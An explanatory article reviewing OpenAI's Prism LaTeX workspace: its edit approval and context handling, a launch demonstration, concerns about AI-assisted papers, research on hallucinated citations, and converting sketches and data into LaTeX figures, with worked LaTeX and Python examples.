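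The Hong Kong library reported in February 2026 that Prism always asked for confirmation before applying a change, even for a typo in a reference. But the label "Undo" suggests that the new text was already in the file while the author was deciding. OpenAI doesn't say whether it was, which would matter mainly if a co-author compiled the paper in the meantime.

OpenAI's product page shows buttons for common tasks, labelled "Summarize", "Proof read" and "Find literature". Users could type any other request. On its help page, OpenAI suggested asking for a 4×4 table, or for a proofread that looked for gaps in logic as well as errors. It also recommended Skills, which are saved instructions for a particular kind of task. One Skill, Paper Review, gave editorial and factual feedback.

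Kevin Weil described a more ambitious use to Latent Space, in which an author gives the assistant the main points of a proof and asks it to write out the rest. The results of such requests need the closest reading, because the model has to invent a step wherever the author's points leave a gap, and a wrong step is hard to spot in fluent mathematical prose.

An author could tell the assistant to answer in the chat without changing the source, which suits a question such as "Does equation 12 follow from equation 9?" Authors could also have several chats open at once, using one to work on a diagram and another to check a calculation. According to the Hong Kong library, by late February Prism also had Agents, which carried out multi-step tasks and could run in parallel.

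OpenAI doesn't say what happens when two chats edit the same passage. One chat might shorten a paragraph while another, still working from the old version, renames a symbol in it. It is probably safest to let only one chat edit a given passage and have the others answer questions or write to separate files.

OpenAI also offered voice editing for "simple changes without interrupting writing or review". It probably suited instructions such as "move this paragraph up" better than equations, because spoken mathematics is ambiguous. "One over x plus one" could mean 1/x + 1 or 1/(x + 1). When the podcast host asked why OpenAI's presenter was typing a long request instead of speaking it, the presenter agreed that voice would have worked.

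The Codex update of March 2026 made the approval step less clear by letting the assistant revise its own work several times in a row. An OpenAI spokesperson told Neowin that scientists kept "full control over their work" but did not say when the author could approve the changes. If approval came only at the end of a long job, the author had to review one large diff instead of several small ones, and people read large diffs less carefully.

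### How much of the paper the model read

When a model answers, it can use only the text it is given, called its context. The presenter told Latent Space that Prism had all of a project's files and "automatically puts them in context". In its launch announcement, OpenAI likewise promised revision with the full document as context, including equations, citations and figures. On its product page, OpenAI also listed past drafts and revisions as context.

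OpenAI hasn't published how Prism selected this material, but its descriptions fit at least two designs. Prism could have sent the text of every file with every request. This is simple and works well for a short paper, but a long thesis with a large bibliography might exceed the amount of text a model can process at once. Or Prism could have sent the request with a list of files, and the model could have searched them and opened the ones that seemed relevant, as coding agents generally do. In the demonstration, the presenter remarked in passing that the assistant was "looking at the files" before it answered, which is slight evidence for the second design.

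If GPT-5.2 misses an equation in the appendix, it may have received the whole paper and overlooked the equation, or it may have chosen which files to open and never seen the appendix. Its answer could sound just as confident in either case, and an author had no documented way to tell which had happened.

Neowin reported that, with the March update, Codex let Prism handle longer jobs through improved "context and memory compaction". Compaction replaces the earlier part of a long session with a shorter summary to make room for new material. The session can then continue for much longer, but the summary can lose details. For example, it might shorten the instruction "use the new notation everywhere except in section 3" to "use the new notation everywhere".

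### An illustration: changing a Fourier convention

Access to the whole paper is useful for changing a mathematical convention, but it isn't enough. The following example is illustrative and does not come from a test of Prism.

The Fourier transform describes a function *f*(*x*), such as a recorded signal, as a mixture of waves. The transform *F*(*k*) gives the amount of each wave, and an inverse formula rebuilds *f* from *F*. The two formulas together need a factor of 1/(2π), which authors put in different places. One common convention puts all of it in the inverse, while the unitary convention puts 1/√(2π) in each formula. Either convention is correct if a paper uses it consistently.

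Suppose a paper uses the first convention, and its authors decide to switch to the unitary one. Some of the formulas change and others don't:

| Formula | Factor in the inverse | Unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Transform | F(k) = ∫ f(x) exp(−ikx) dx | F(k) = 1/√(2π) ∫ f(x) exp(−ikx) dx |
| Inverse | f(x) = 1/(2π) ∫ F(k) exp(ikx) dk | f(x) = 1/√(2π) ∫ F(k) exp(ikx) dk |
| Parseval's formula | ∫ ∣f∣² dx = 1/(2π) ∫ ∣F∣² dk | ∫ ∣f∣² dx = ∫ ∣F∣² dk |
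| Convolution theorem, for h = f ∗ g | H(k) = F(k) G(k) | H(k) = √(2π) F(k) G(k) |
| Derivative rule | transform of f′ is ik F(k) | transform of f′ is ik F(k) |

All these changes follow from the first row. The unitary transform is the old one divided by √(2π), so an author can replace each old *F* with √(2π) times the new one.

Parseval's formula gives the total energy of a signal, which is the same whether summed over *x* or *k*. The ∣*F*∣² in the formula becomes 2π times the new ∣*F*∣², and this 2π cancels the 1/(2π) in front.

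The convolution theorem describes what happens when one function filters or blurs another. The filtered signal is *h* = *f* ∗ *g*, and in the old convention its transform is the product *FG*. After the substitution, the left side is √(2π) *H* and the right side is 2π *FG*. Dividing both sides by √(2π) gives *H* = √(2π) *FG*, which has an extra factor of √(2π). The derivative rule has one transform on each side, so the factors cancel and the rule doesn't change.

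Now suppose the definition is in `main.tex`, Parseval's formula is in `methods.tex` and the convolution theorem is in `appendix.tex`. An author who pastes only the definition into a chatbot will get back a correct new definition, and the rest of the paper will contradict it. Searching the project for 2π will turn up Parseval's formula. But it won't turn up this line in the appendix, because the old form of the convolution theorem has no 2π in it:

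```latex
H(k) = F(k)\,G(k)
```

To change this line, the assistant has to open the appendix and use the surrounding text to identify the three letters as Fourier transforms. GPT-5.2 could surely state both versions of the theorem, which are in any textbook on the subject. The risk was that it wouldn't connect the appendix with the request.

If the assistant misses the line, the paper still compiles, but every filtered signal the authors calculate from that line is too small by a factor of √(2π), or about 2.5, and its energy is too small by 2π, or about 6.3. For example, let *f* and *g* both be exp(−*x*²/2). The energy of the filtered signal is π√(2π), about 7.87, but combining the old convolution theorem with the new Parseval's formula gives √(π/2), about 1.25. The error would be hard to see in a plot because it changes only the curve's height.

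The missed equation doesn't appear in the diff either, because the diff shows only the equations that the model changed. Keep and Undo protect an author only against bad edits, not omissions. In a case like this, the author would do better to first ask for a list of every equation in the project that involves a transform, with its file and whether it needs to change. The author can check that list against the PDF before accepting any edits.

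Some of the work is outside the text. If an image file in the project plots *F*(*k*), its vertical axis still uses the old convention, and somebody has to rerun the code that produced the image.

### The launch demonstration

The best public record of GPT-5.2 being used in Prism is the launch-day demonstration for Latent Space. The presenter gave the assistant three tasks involving text or equations, using a paper on black holes by Alex Lupsasca, the physicist who described editing draft papers with ChatGPT.

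First, the presenter asked the assistant to proofread the introduction paragraph by paragraph and suggest ways to simplify it. The assistant proposed changes in several places. The presenter said "YOLO" and kept them all at once, while the host hoped aloud that it was all true. They were joking, and the paper was only an example for the demo. Nobody read the edits aloud, so viewers can't tell from the recording whether the changes improved the introduction.

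The second task was a check on the physics. Lupsasca's paper presents new symmetries of an equation for waves around a black hole. In this setting a symmetry is an operator, meaning a rule that turns one function into another, that turns every solution of the equation into another solution. A simpler equation shows what the check involves:

> ∂²ψ/∂x² + ∂²ψ/∂y² = 0

Differentiating any solution ψ with respect to *x* gives another solution, so differentiation is a symmetry. Multiplying ψ by *x* is not a symmetry, because it makes the left side of the equation 2 ∂ψ/∂x, which usually isn't zero. To check an operator, one applies it to a solution, substitutes the result into the equation, and calculates whether the left side is zero.

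The presenter asked the assistant in a separate chat to verify, without editing the source, that an operator called H₊ was a symmetry of the paper's equation. The assistant worked through the derivation and confirmed that it was. This took less than a minute and a half, according to the transcript's timestamps.

That is quick for a calculation of this kind, but the test was easy to pass because the expected answer was in both the request and the paper, which the assistant had in its context. Changing a sign in H₊ beforehand would have been a harder and more useful test, because an assistant that did the calculation would have reported that the altered operator failed.

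While that was running, the presenter asked for 30 minutes of lecture notes on Riemannian curvature, the mathematics of curved space that general relativity uses. The assistant wrote six pages, with some examples, to a new file in about a minute and a half. The presenter looked through the notes and called them "a reasonable set of notes". Curvature is a standard subject with many published treatments, so this task showed the assistant's speed more than its depth of knowledge. ChatGPT could also have written the same notes without access to the paper.

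The live demonstration showed that these functions existed, were fast and could run at the same time, but not how often they made mistakes. OpenAI chose the paper and the few tasks, and nobody checked the proofreading, the derivation or the notes in front of the audience. People in the room could compare only one result with an original, a whiteboard diagram that the assistant converted to LaTeX, and one corner of the LaTeX version needed moving.

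The Hong Kong library's tests were smaller but included more checking. The reviewer uploaded a screenshot of equations and had the assistant place its LaTeX versions beside the image to compare them. The LaTeX was correct, and the assistant also recognized that the screenshot used different notations for the same thing, such as bold letters and arrows for vectors.

The reviewer gave the assistant a photograph of handwritten chemical equations and asked it to check them as well as convert them. The assistant found that the equations were unbalanced, with different numbers of atoms on the two sides, and corrected them. This helps authors with their own drafts, but a historian transcribing an old notebook would need to tell the assistant to leave the mistakes in.

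The assistant did less well at writing new prose. Its passage for the paper's Related Work section covered five articles in two sentences, which the library called quite thin. The library thought Prism would not and should not write a paper for its author.

### The models that replaced GPT-5.2

These judgments apply to GPT-5.2, which Prism used for only about five weeks before OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.3 in the March update. The Hong Kong library published its review days before that update.

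OpenAI's later descriptions of Prism are vague about its models. The late-May help page refers only to "frontier models", and the product page mentions ChatGPT and Codex without a version number.

Prism is unlikely to have stayed on GPT-5.3, given changes elsewhere at OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* (2026), OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.2 Thinking on 5 June, after three months as a legacy option. By July, OpenAI had announced in the Serbian version of its release notes, *Белешке о издању* (2026), that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on 31 August for everyone signed in with ChatGPT, and had recommended GPT-5.6 Terra instead.

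Prism's users signed in with ChatGPT accounts and its assistant ran on Codex, so Prism probably went through the same model changes. But neither notice mentions Prism, and OpenAI could have set its model separately. GPT-5.3 is the only confirmed successor.

The later models were presumably better at the tasks in the demonstration, so an author who used Prism in the autumn may have had a much better assistant than the February reviewers did. Not knowing which model Prism used is a nuisance for anyone who has to name it in a paper, and someone who used Prism in July could not have found the answer on OpenAI's help page.

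### Whether easier drafting means more weak papers

The main objection to Prism was that it would make low-quality AI-written papers easier to produce. Techdirt's *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears* describes scientists who were already worried about such papers, and quotes an Ars Technica report that the launch met "immediate skepticism from researchers" for this reason.

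Nature reported that Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist at the University of Regensburg, used Prism to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment that had never taken place.

Wimmer's write-up shows how little work it now takes to make up an experiment, though it doesn't show that a journal would have accepted one. People could make up experiments long before AI, but writing a fake paper took hours and some knowledge of the field's conventions, which discouraged people from trying. Peer reviewers still need hours to read a fake paper.

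In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues used software to detect signs of AI in the abstracts of about two million preprints from arXiv, the biology repository bioRxiv and the social science repository SSRN. They then compared how many preprints researchers posted before and after the first such sign. The number rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on the other two.

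They also found that polished writing had become a much less reliable sign of quality. More complex language went with a better chance of later journal publication among papers without signs of AI, but a worse chance among papers with them. This doesn't mean that using AI makes a paper bad. Output rose most among researchers who were probably not native English speakers, and some of their additional papers may be good work that language barriers had held back.

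In the second study, Gartenberg (2026) analyzed submissions to the management journal Organization Science, which rose by 42% after ChatGPT launched. Submissions that a detector rated as 0–15% AI fell sharply, while every category with more AI grew. The shares had been flat before the launch. By February 2026, most submissions used AI.

Detection software makes mistakes, and it can't distinguish an author who had AI invent an argument from one who had it polish every sentence. Researchers who start using AI may also have been about to write more anyway. But editors at Organization Science are receiving many more papers, with much more AI use in them, and the shift is too large and too closely timed for detector errors alone to explain.

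Neither study provides much evidence about Prism, because the preprints in the first predate its launch and the second ends a few weeks after it. Management researchers also seldom write in LaTeX. ChatGPT could already write a complete LaTeX paper in 2025, and pasting it into Overleaf took a minute or two. Prism removed that step, made revision easier and was free, so it probably added only a little to a flood of papers that was already well under way.

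Prism may have had more effect on how papers look. Singh (2025), writing about arXiv for the research institute Data & Society, argues that presentation no longer means what it used to, because AI can produce the form of scholarship without the substance. A properly typeset paper with numbered equations used to be weak evidence that its author had spent time in a field where people write that way, but it no longer is when the editor fixes its own LaTeX errors.

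Some of the extra papers are ones that specialists had wanted to write for years. In *Adventures in using AI to write papers* (2026), the crime analyst Wheeler describes using spare credits on a $20 monthly subscription to have AI tools work on a backlog of ideas. Only one paper took more than a day, mostly because its statistical models ran for over ten hours and then failed, until Wheeler had the AI switch to a faster one. Wheeler knows the field and can judge the results, but the papers still need reviewers, and there are no more reviewers than before.

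Weil replied to critics that AI should work openly inside the research workflow, with researchers accountable for what they publish. Prism partly did this by showing authors each proposed change and leaving the decision to them, which is more open than a chatbot that returns a rewritten page. But authors could decide on a whole set of edits with a single click, as the presenter showed with Lupsasca's introduction.

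Prism showed the model's proposed edits to the author, but a reader or journal editor receives a PDF that doesn't distinguish the author's sentences from the model's. OpenAI mentions no label for AI-written passages, and no record that an author could send to a journal, in its launch announcement, product page or help page. Prism had to track proposed edits to offer Keep and Undo, so a summary of the ones the author kept seems feasible. It would have made disclosure easier for honest authors, though a dishonest one could have avoided this by copying the text into another editor.

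Writers can disclose their use of AI without special software. The Hong Kong library ended its review of Prism with a note that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini Pro 3 and Notion AI had helped to edit the review. Techdirt points to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, which requires authors to disclose their use of AI.

People outside Prism also pushed for accountability. Singh reports that in October 2025, before Prism existed, arXiv stopped posting computer science review articles and position papers unless their authors could prove that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. According to 404 Media, arXiv also decided to ban authors for a year if they submit obviously AI-generated work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that authors are responsible for any errors, plagiarism or incorrect references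 that AI tools put into their papers. Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing* (2026) called on peer reviewers and arXiv's moderators to be less lazy, but doubted that they would be.

The ban gives authors a strong reason to read what they keep. It works best against careless errors, such as a fabricated reference or a chatbot's remark left in the text. An invented experiment with tidy prose and plausible numbers isn't obviously AI-generated, and having to press Keep won't stop someone who sets out to write one.

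## Finding and managing citations

Prism's assistant could find papers to cite, add them to the BibTeX file and cite them in the text. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said the assistant could search for relevant literature, for example on arXiv, and help revise the text in light of the results. On its help page, OpenAI suggested asking the assistant to add a bibliography to the paper, including related work the author may have missed.

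### One reference, from search to bibliography

Suppose an author has written that researchers posted more preprints after they began using AI, and asks the assistant for a source. The request is invented, but a suitable paper exists: the 2025 study of two million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues. If the assistant finds it and the author keeps the suggestion, the .bib file gains a record like this:

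```bibtex
@article{kusumegi2025,
  author  = {Kusumegi, K. and Yang, X. and others},
  title   = {Scientific production in the era of
             large language models},
  journal = {Science},
  year    = {2025},
  volume  = {390},
  number  = {6779},
  pages   = {1240--1243},
  doi     = {10.1126/science.adw3000}
}
```

The sentence in the paper gains a command with the same key:

```latex
Researchers posted more preprints after they began
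using AI~\cite{kusumegi2025}.
```

After compiling, the sentence ends with a number in square brackets. In BibTeX's "plain" style, which prints "and others" as "et al.", the bibliography has this entry beside the same number:

> K. Kusumegi, X. Yang, et al. Scientific production in the era of large language models. *Science*, 390(6779):1240–1243, 2025.

The last field in the record, the DOI, is a permanent identifier for the paper. The plain style doesn't print it, but it is the most useful field for checking a reference because looking it up leads to the publisher's page.

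At a press demonstration that Engadget attended, an OpenAI employee had GPT-5.2 find relevant papers, work them into a draft and write the bibliography. OpenAI didn't explain in its launch announcement or on its help page whether the model composed each record itself or copied it from a database, which would be much safer.

Seah, the Singapore librarian, tried the search on a short mathematical document and ran the same request twice. Only Euclid's *Elements* was suggested both times. The suggestions changed again when the assistant wrote the .bib file. A 1990 book by Eves that the assistant had suggested in the chat was missing from the file, and similar titles seemed to have replaced it. An author who checked only the list in the chat would have missed these changes.

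None of the references looked invented to Seah, though two were behind paywalls and hard to verify. The formatting worked, except that the assistant added an unnecessary "References" heading and put the bibliography at the end of a section instead of the end of the document. This was an easy test, because geometry has many famous books that a model is likely to know.

### Zotero and the "[?]" fault

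Authors who kept their references in Zotero could import them into Prism. Zotero usually copies a saved paper's record from the publisher's page or a library database, so no language model has to write it. According to Seah's comparison, Overleaf connects to reference managers only for paying users, but it supports Mendeley and Papers as well as Zotero.

Prism could import a personal Zotero library but not a shared group library. A lab with a group library had to copy the records into someone's personal library, or export them as a .bib file and upload that. The uploaded file didn't change when a colleague corrected a record in Zotero, so someone had to replace it.

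The connection could also get stuck after an author changed Zotero accounts or API keys, the codes that let one program use another. Only OpenAI's support staff could remove the old link, and they needed the author's numeric Zotero ID, not the username, to do it.

A more common problem was a citation that printed as "[?]", which means that LaTeX has no bibliography entry for its key. This is normal after the first compile pass. If it persists, the key may be misspelled, or LaTeX may not be loading the .bib file. OpenAI's help page covers a more puzzling case, in which the file exists and the bibliography commands are present but the question mark stays. The suggested cure is to make sure that the main document includes the bibliography, with these two lines for a file called `refs.bib`:

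```latex
\bibliographystyle{plain}
\bibliography{refs}
```

The first line sets the format, and the second gives the file's name without its extension. Both lines go in the main file, where the bibliography should appear. Papers that use the newer biblatex package need different commands.

A "[?]" is annoying but at least visible, unlike a false record.

### Three ways a reference can be wrong

| Error | Example | How to catch it |
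|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Kusumegi and colleagues appear as authors of a paper they never wrote | Search for the title and look up the DOI |
| The work is real but some details are wrong | The record has the right title but the wrong year, or a co-author who had no part in the study | Compare the record with the publisher's |
| The work is real but does not support the sentence | "AI makes research papers worse" cites Kusumegi and colleagues | Read the study |

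Software can do most of the checking for invented papers and wrong details by comparing records with a database. It helps little with unsupported claims. In the table's last example, every field in the record could be correct, but the study didn't show that AI made papers worse. Only someone who knows what the study measured would notice this.

Invented references often look convincing because models assemble them from real parts. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes one that named real specialists, a real journal and a plausible volume, with a DOI that began correctly but did not resolve.

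Naddaf and Quill also report a case that is harder to classify. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got an alert about a citation in a dental journal but didn't recognize the cited work, which was listed under Cabanac's name. The title resembled that of a 2021 preprint by Cabanac, but the citation gave *Nature* as the journal. The DOI didn't lead to the preprint, so looking it up would have exposed the error. A co-author of the dental paper said that a language model had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting.

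Citation-checking software also makes mistakes. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. A later version, which went back to the source files of 50 surveys, put the rate at about 0.14%. The first figure was too high because the software had extracted and classified the references badly.

### How often models get references wrong

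A model without web search has to produce references from memory, which it does poorly. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. The test included some small and old models, but the five released in 2026 still invented 35.3% of their references.

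OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave an entirely correct reference in 48.1% of its responses. Across all models, references to real papers usually had the right journal and year, but only about half had the right authors. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were made up.

These rates may be somewhat higher than in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was a fake one that had appeared in a published paper, so there may not always have been an obvious real paper to name.

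Web search helps, but it leaves many smaller errors. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search to write BibTeX records for 931 papers, given each paper's title and first author. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the records were right in every field (46.1% for GPT-5). Most errors were omissions, such as a missing DOI or issue number, and only 1.8% of fields contained made-up values.

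This was an easier task than the one Topaz and colleagues set, because the models already had a specific paper to look for. Similar percentages in the two studies therefore don't mean that search makes no difference.

Field accuracy was lowest for recent papers, at 65.0% for those from 2025 and 2026 compared with 92.7% for highly cited older papers. GPT-5 got every field right in only 23% of the recent records. That is a poor result for anyone using an assistant to find new preprints, which are the papers least likely to be in its training data.

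A better method is to use the model to find the paper and ordinary software to fetch the record. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this with the Zotero Translation Server, which turns web pages and identifiers into Zotero records. After the models revised their entries against the fetched records, 78.3% were entirely correct. This result probably overstates the gain somewhat, because the researchers also used that server to build much of their answer key, but it makes sense that copying a record works better than reconstructing it.

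Tay, who heads data services at Seah's library, found much the same with dedicated academic search tools such as Elicit and Consensus. In a test of 100 references, these tools almost never invented a work, because they retrieve real papers and use code to verify each citation. The remaining problems were small errors copied from the databases and real papers that didn't support the claims.

Nobody appears to have measured how often Prism got references wrong. Seah's test is the closest thing to a check, but it covered only one document. Results for GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 don't necessarily apply to Prism, which used other models for at least part of its existence and may have searched differently.

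One benchmark includes Prism, but it measures how well editors repair LaTeX compile errors, not how well they find citations. In *Bibby AI*, Jain, Yadav and Karpathy (2026) compare Prism with their own editor and report that Prism fixed 68.4% of faults such as an undefined `\cite` or `\ref`, while their editor fixed 88.6%. These figures deserve little trust. The paper describes Prism as running on GPT-4o, which contradicts OpenAI. It also cites an OpenAI technical report on Prism dated 2024, which can't be right as it stands because OpenAI launched Prism well after that.

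### Fabricated references in published papers

References like these are getting past co-authors, reviewers and editors. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the audit that found the most affected papers, which Topaz led for The Lancet. In *GhostCite* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues checked eight AI and computer security venues. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) covers NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education. Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI to check a random sample from five large publishers.

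| Source | Papers checked | Papers with at least one fabricated or untraceable reference |
|---|---|---|
| CIDRAP, on the Lancet audit | 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers | 1 in 2,828 in 2023; 1 in 458 in 2025; 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 papers, 2020–2025 | 0.89% on average before 2025; 1.61% in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | 53 papers, or 1.1% |
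| *Testing Our Foundations* | Papers from a 2026 computing education conference, SIGCSE TS | 2.3% |
| Naddaf and Quill | More than 4,000 publications from 2025 | At least 65, or about 1.6% |

AI isn't responsible for all of these. The earlier average in *GhostCite* includes years before ChatGPT, when authors were already garbling titles and copying bad references from one another. The sharp rise since then is harder to explain without AI.

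In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in four collections. To account for older errors, they measured how far untraceable references had risen above their level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on the social science site SSRN. They estimated a total excess of 146,932 references for 2025. Papers with more signs of AI writing had more untraceable references, usually one or two among many genuine ones.

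The exact rate of fabricated references is still very uncertain. The Lancet audit, which also used PubMed Central, found that the rate had reached 51.3 per 10,000 papers by the end of 2025. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate. The Lancet audit started from each reference's identifier, so it probably missed fakes without one. Zhao and colleagues counted any unexplained rise in failed matches, which could include some real works. The true figure may well be between the two, but both teams found a steep increase from 2024 onward.

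Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained untraceable references and found that 85.3% of the suspect references remained. Three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 affected NeurIPS papers.

### Who checks the references

When a reporter asked about fake citations at the press demonstration, Kevin Weil said that nothing in Prism "absolves the scientist of the responsibility to verify" references, but that Prism could speed up the process. According to CERN Courier (2026), hallucinated references can lead to a one-year ban from arXiv.

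Weil was right about who is responsible for checking references, but many researchers don't do it. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% admitted to copying BibTeX records without checking them, and 76.7% of the reviewers said they didn't inspect references thoroughly. A tool that adds references faster will probably add more unchecked ones, unless it also makes checking easier.

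Prism made checking citations a little easier. The author could see and reject proposed edits, read the .bib file alongside the paper, and use Zotero to avoid records written by the model. But OpenAI's launch announcement and help page describe no automatic check of new records, such as a warning when a DOI is dead or belongs to another paper. Such a check was feasible in early 2026. Naddaf and Quill mention CheckIfExist, an open-source tool that looks up references in scholarly databases. Its developer described it in a preprint the same month Prism launched. A similar check in Prism would have caught many invented works and wrong details before the author pressed Keep.

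It wouldn't have caught citations of real papers that don't support the text, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common than invented ones. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, similarly calls inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI citations the bigger problem. Prism could have helped by showing the relevant passage of the cited paper beside the author's sentence. OpenAI doesn't describe such a feature, and it would have been difficult to offer for papers behind a paywall, like the two that Seah struggled to verify.

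Newcomers to a field are the least likely to notice when an assistant gets a reference wrong, while experienced researchers can often spot the error because they know the literature. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with untraceable references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors.

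## Diagrams, figures and data visualization

Prism could turn a photograph of a sketch or a handwritten equation into LaTeX code. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said this would save hours of work on graphics.

### From a photograph to code

The author uploaded a photograph in the chat and explained what it showed and where the result should go. GPT-5.2 wrote the code. The author kept it, compiled the paper, compared the PDF with the photograph and asked for corrections.

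The model writes new commands that should reproduce the picture in the photograph, rather than tracing its lines. It uses TikZ for a diagram and ordinary LaTeX for an equation. The author gets clean lines and labels in the paper's own font, and can edit them later. But if the model leaves out an arrow, the mistake can be hard to notice because the drawing still looks clean.

Equations have the same problem. Suppose an author photographs the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod, and gets this code:

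```latex
\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}
  = \kappa \frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}
```

If the model mistakes a handwritten κ for a *k*, the equation still compiles, but it is wrong if the paper already uses *k* for something else. Access to the whole project could help, because the model might find the definition of κ in the paragraph above.

Some users had trouble uploading images to Prism. In the OpenAI forum thread *I'm unable to upload files in Prism*, one of them asked which image formats it supported. The person who replied didn't work for OpenAI and could only suggest the help page, which doesn't list any supported formats.

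### The whiteboard demonstration

OpenAI's presenter showed Latent Space the conversion on launch day, using a commutative diagram. In such a diagram, letters stand for mathematical objects and arrows for maps between them, and every route from one object to another gives the same result. One of the speakers called putting these diagrams into LaTeX "an absolute nightmare".

The presenter uploaded a photo of a whiteboard diagram, asked for a TikZ version at the top of the introduction, and added "Make sure you get the details right." The presenter then started two other jobs and compiled the paper about three minutes after the request. The first reaction was that Prism had "nailed it".

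Then somebody suggested checking the details, and the corner labelled C was in the wrong place. The presenter called the result good enough. Someone asked for C to be moved, but the conversation turned to voice control and the lecture notes without anyone looking at a corrected version.

A misplaced corner is easy to see and does little harm, since the mathematical content is in the arrows and labels. Nobody checked these one by one, although a serious error would most likely be there.

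### A square with two labels swapped

Here is an invented example of such an error. Someone draws a square on a whiteboard with A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right. Each letter stands for the real numbers, and there are four arrows:

- *f*, from A to B, doubles a number.
- *h*, from B to D, adds 2.
- *g*, from A to C, adds 1.
- *k*, from C to D, doubles a number.

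The square commutes. Starting from 3, the route through B gives 6 and then 8, and the route through C gives 4 and then 8. In general, 2*x* + 2 = 2(*x* + 1).

The code is short with tikz-cd, a package built on TikZ for these diagrams:

```latex
\begin{tikzcd}
A \arrow[r, "f"] \arrow[d, "g"'] & B \arrow[d, "h"] \\
C \arrow[r, "k"'] & D
\end{tikzcd}
```

`&` starts a new column and `\\` starts a new row. The letters `r` and `d` point an arrow right or down, and an apostrophe after a label moves the label to the other side of its arrow.

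In a cramped sketch, *g* and *k* may both end up near the corner C, where a model could easily mix them up:

```latex
\begin{tikzcd}
A \arrow[r, "f"] \arrow[d, "k"'] & B \arrow[d, "h"] \\
C \arrow[r, "g"'] & D
\end{tikzcd}
```

This compiles without an error message and looks just as good. But the route through C now doubles before adding 1, so 3 becomes 7, and the square no longer commutes. To catch this, the author has to compare each arrow's start, end and label with the sketch.

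### Whether Prism could plot data

At launch, Prism could write plotting commands for LaTeX to run, but OpenAI didn't say it could analyze data. The launch announcement mentions figures and diagrams but not data files, analysis code or plots. Neowin reported that the Codex update of 4 March 2026 let users run code, analyze data and generate figures inside Prism.

Neither OpenAI's product page nor its help page mentions the new plotting and data analysis functions, though the product page does list "Image to code". It is therefore unclear which programming languages and data formats worked, or how large a file could be.

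The difference between writing a plot and analyzing data matters for checking. Suppose an author weighs a growing crystal once a minute and gets 20.1, 23.4, 26.2 and 29.8 grams. PGFPlots, a LaTeX package for plots, can draw the four points from this code:

```latex
\begin{tikzpicture}
\begin{axis}[xlabel={Time (min)}, ylabel={Mass (g)}]
\addplot coordinates
  {(0,20.1) (1,23.4) (2,26.2) (3,29.8)};
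\end{axis}
\end{tikzpicture}
```

Prism probably supported PGFPlots from the start, since the "jet" and "cool" colour schemes in Seah's 3D plot are both settings in that package.

The numbers here are written into the code, so LaTeX can't detect a wrong one. If the model types 22.6 instead of 26.2, the crystal appears to shrink after the first minute, and a reader could mistake the dip for a finding. The plot also doesn't update if the author later corrects a measurement in the data file. Someone therefore has to check the numbers against the data, and again whenever the data change.

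It is safer to have LaTeX read the file. If the measurements are in `data.csv`, with columns called `time` and `mass`, this line replaces the `\addplot` command:

```latex
\addplot table [x=time, y=mass, col sep=comma] {data.csv};
```

The model no longer has to copy measurements, and corrections to the file appear in the plot after the next compile. So an author could plot a data file in Prism without the March update if the file already held the numbers to plot.

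Raw data usually need some work first. If the author weighed the crystal several times each minute, a short Python program can calculate the averages:

```python
import pandas as pd
raw = pd.read_csv("readings.csv")
means = raw.groupby("time")["mass"].mean()
means.to_csv("means.csv")
```

LaTeX can then plot `means.csv` in the same way. Before the March update, the author had to run a program like this outside Prism. One option was the separate ChatGPT tool described in OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, which runs Python on uploaded data and can return a chart as an image. After the update, Prism's assistant could do the calculation itself.

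Running code avoids copying errors, but the author still has to read the program. If the scale recorded a failed reading as 0, for example, the program would average readings of 26.1, 26.3 and 0 grams to about 17.5 grams, although the two good readings average 26.2. The program would still run and the paper would still compile without an error.

### What early users got

On 29 January 2026, two days after the launch, Anand tried a harder conversion and described it in *OpenAI Prism for LaTeX*. Anand gave Prism an image of part of a paper and asked for the LaTeX. The result had too many errors to list, and Anand gave no examples, so it is unclear whether most were in the text, the equations or the layout. Anand still called Prism a "useful accelerator" for people who were experimenting rather than publishing.

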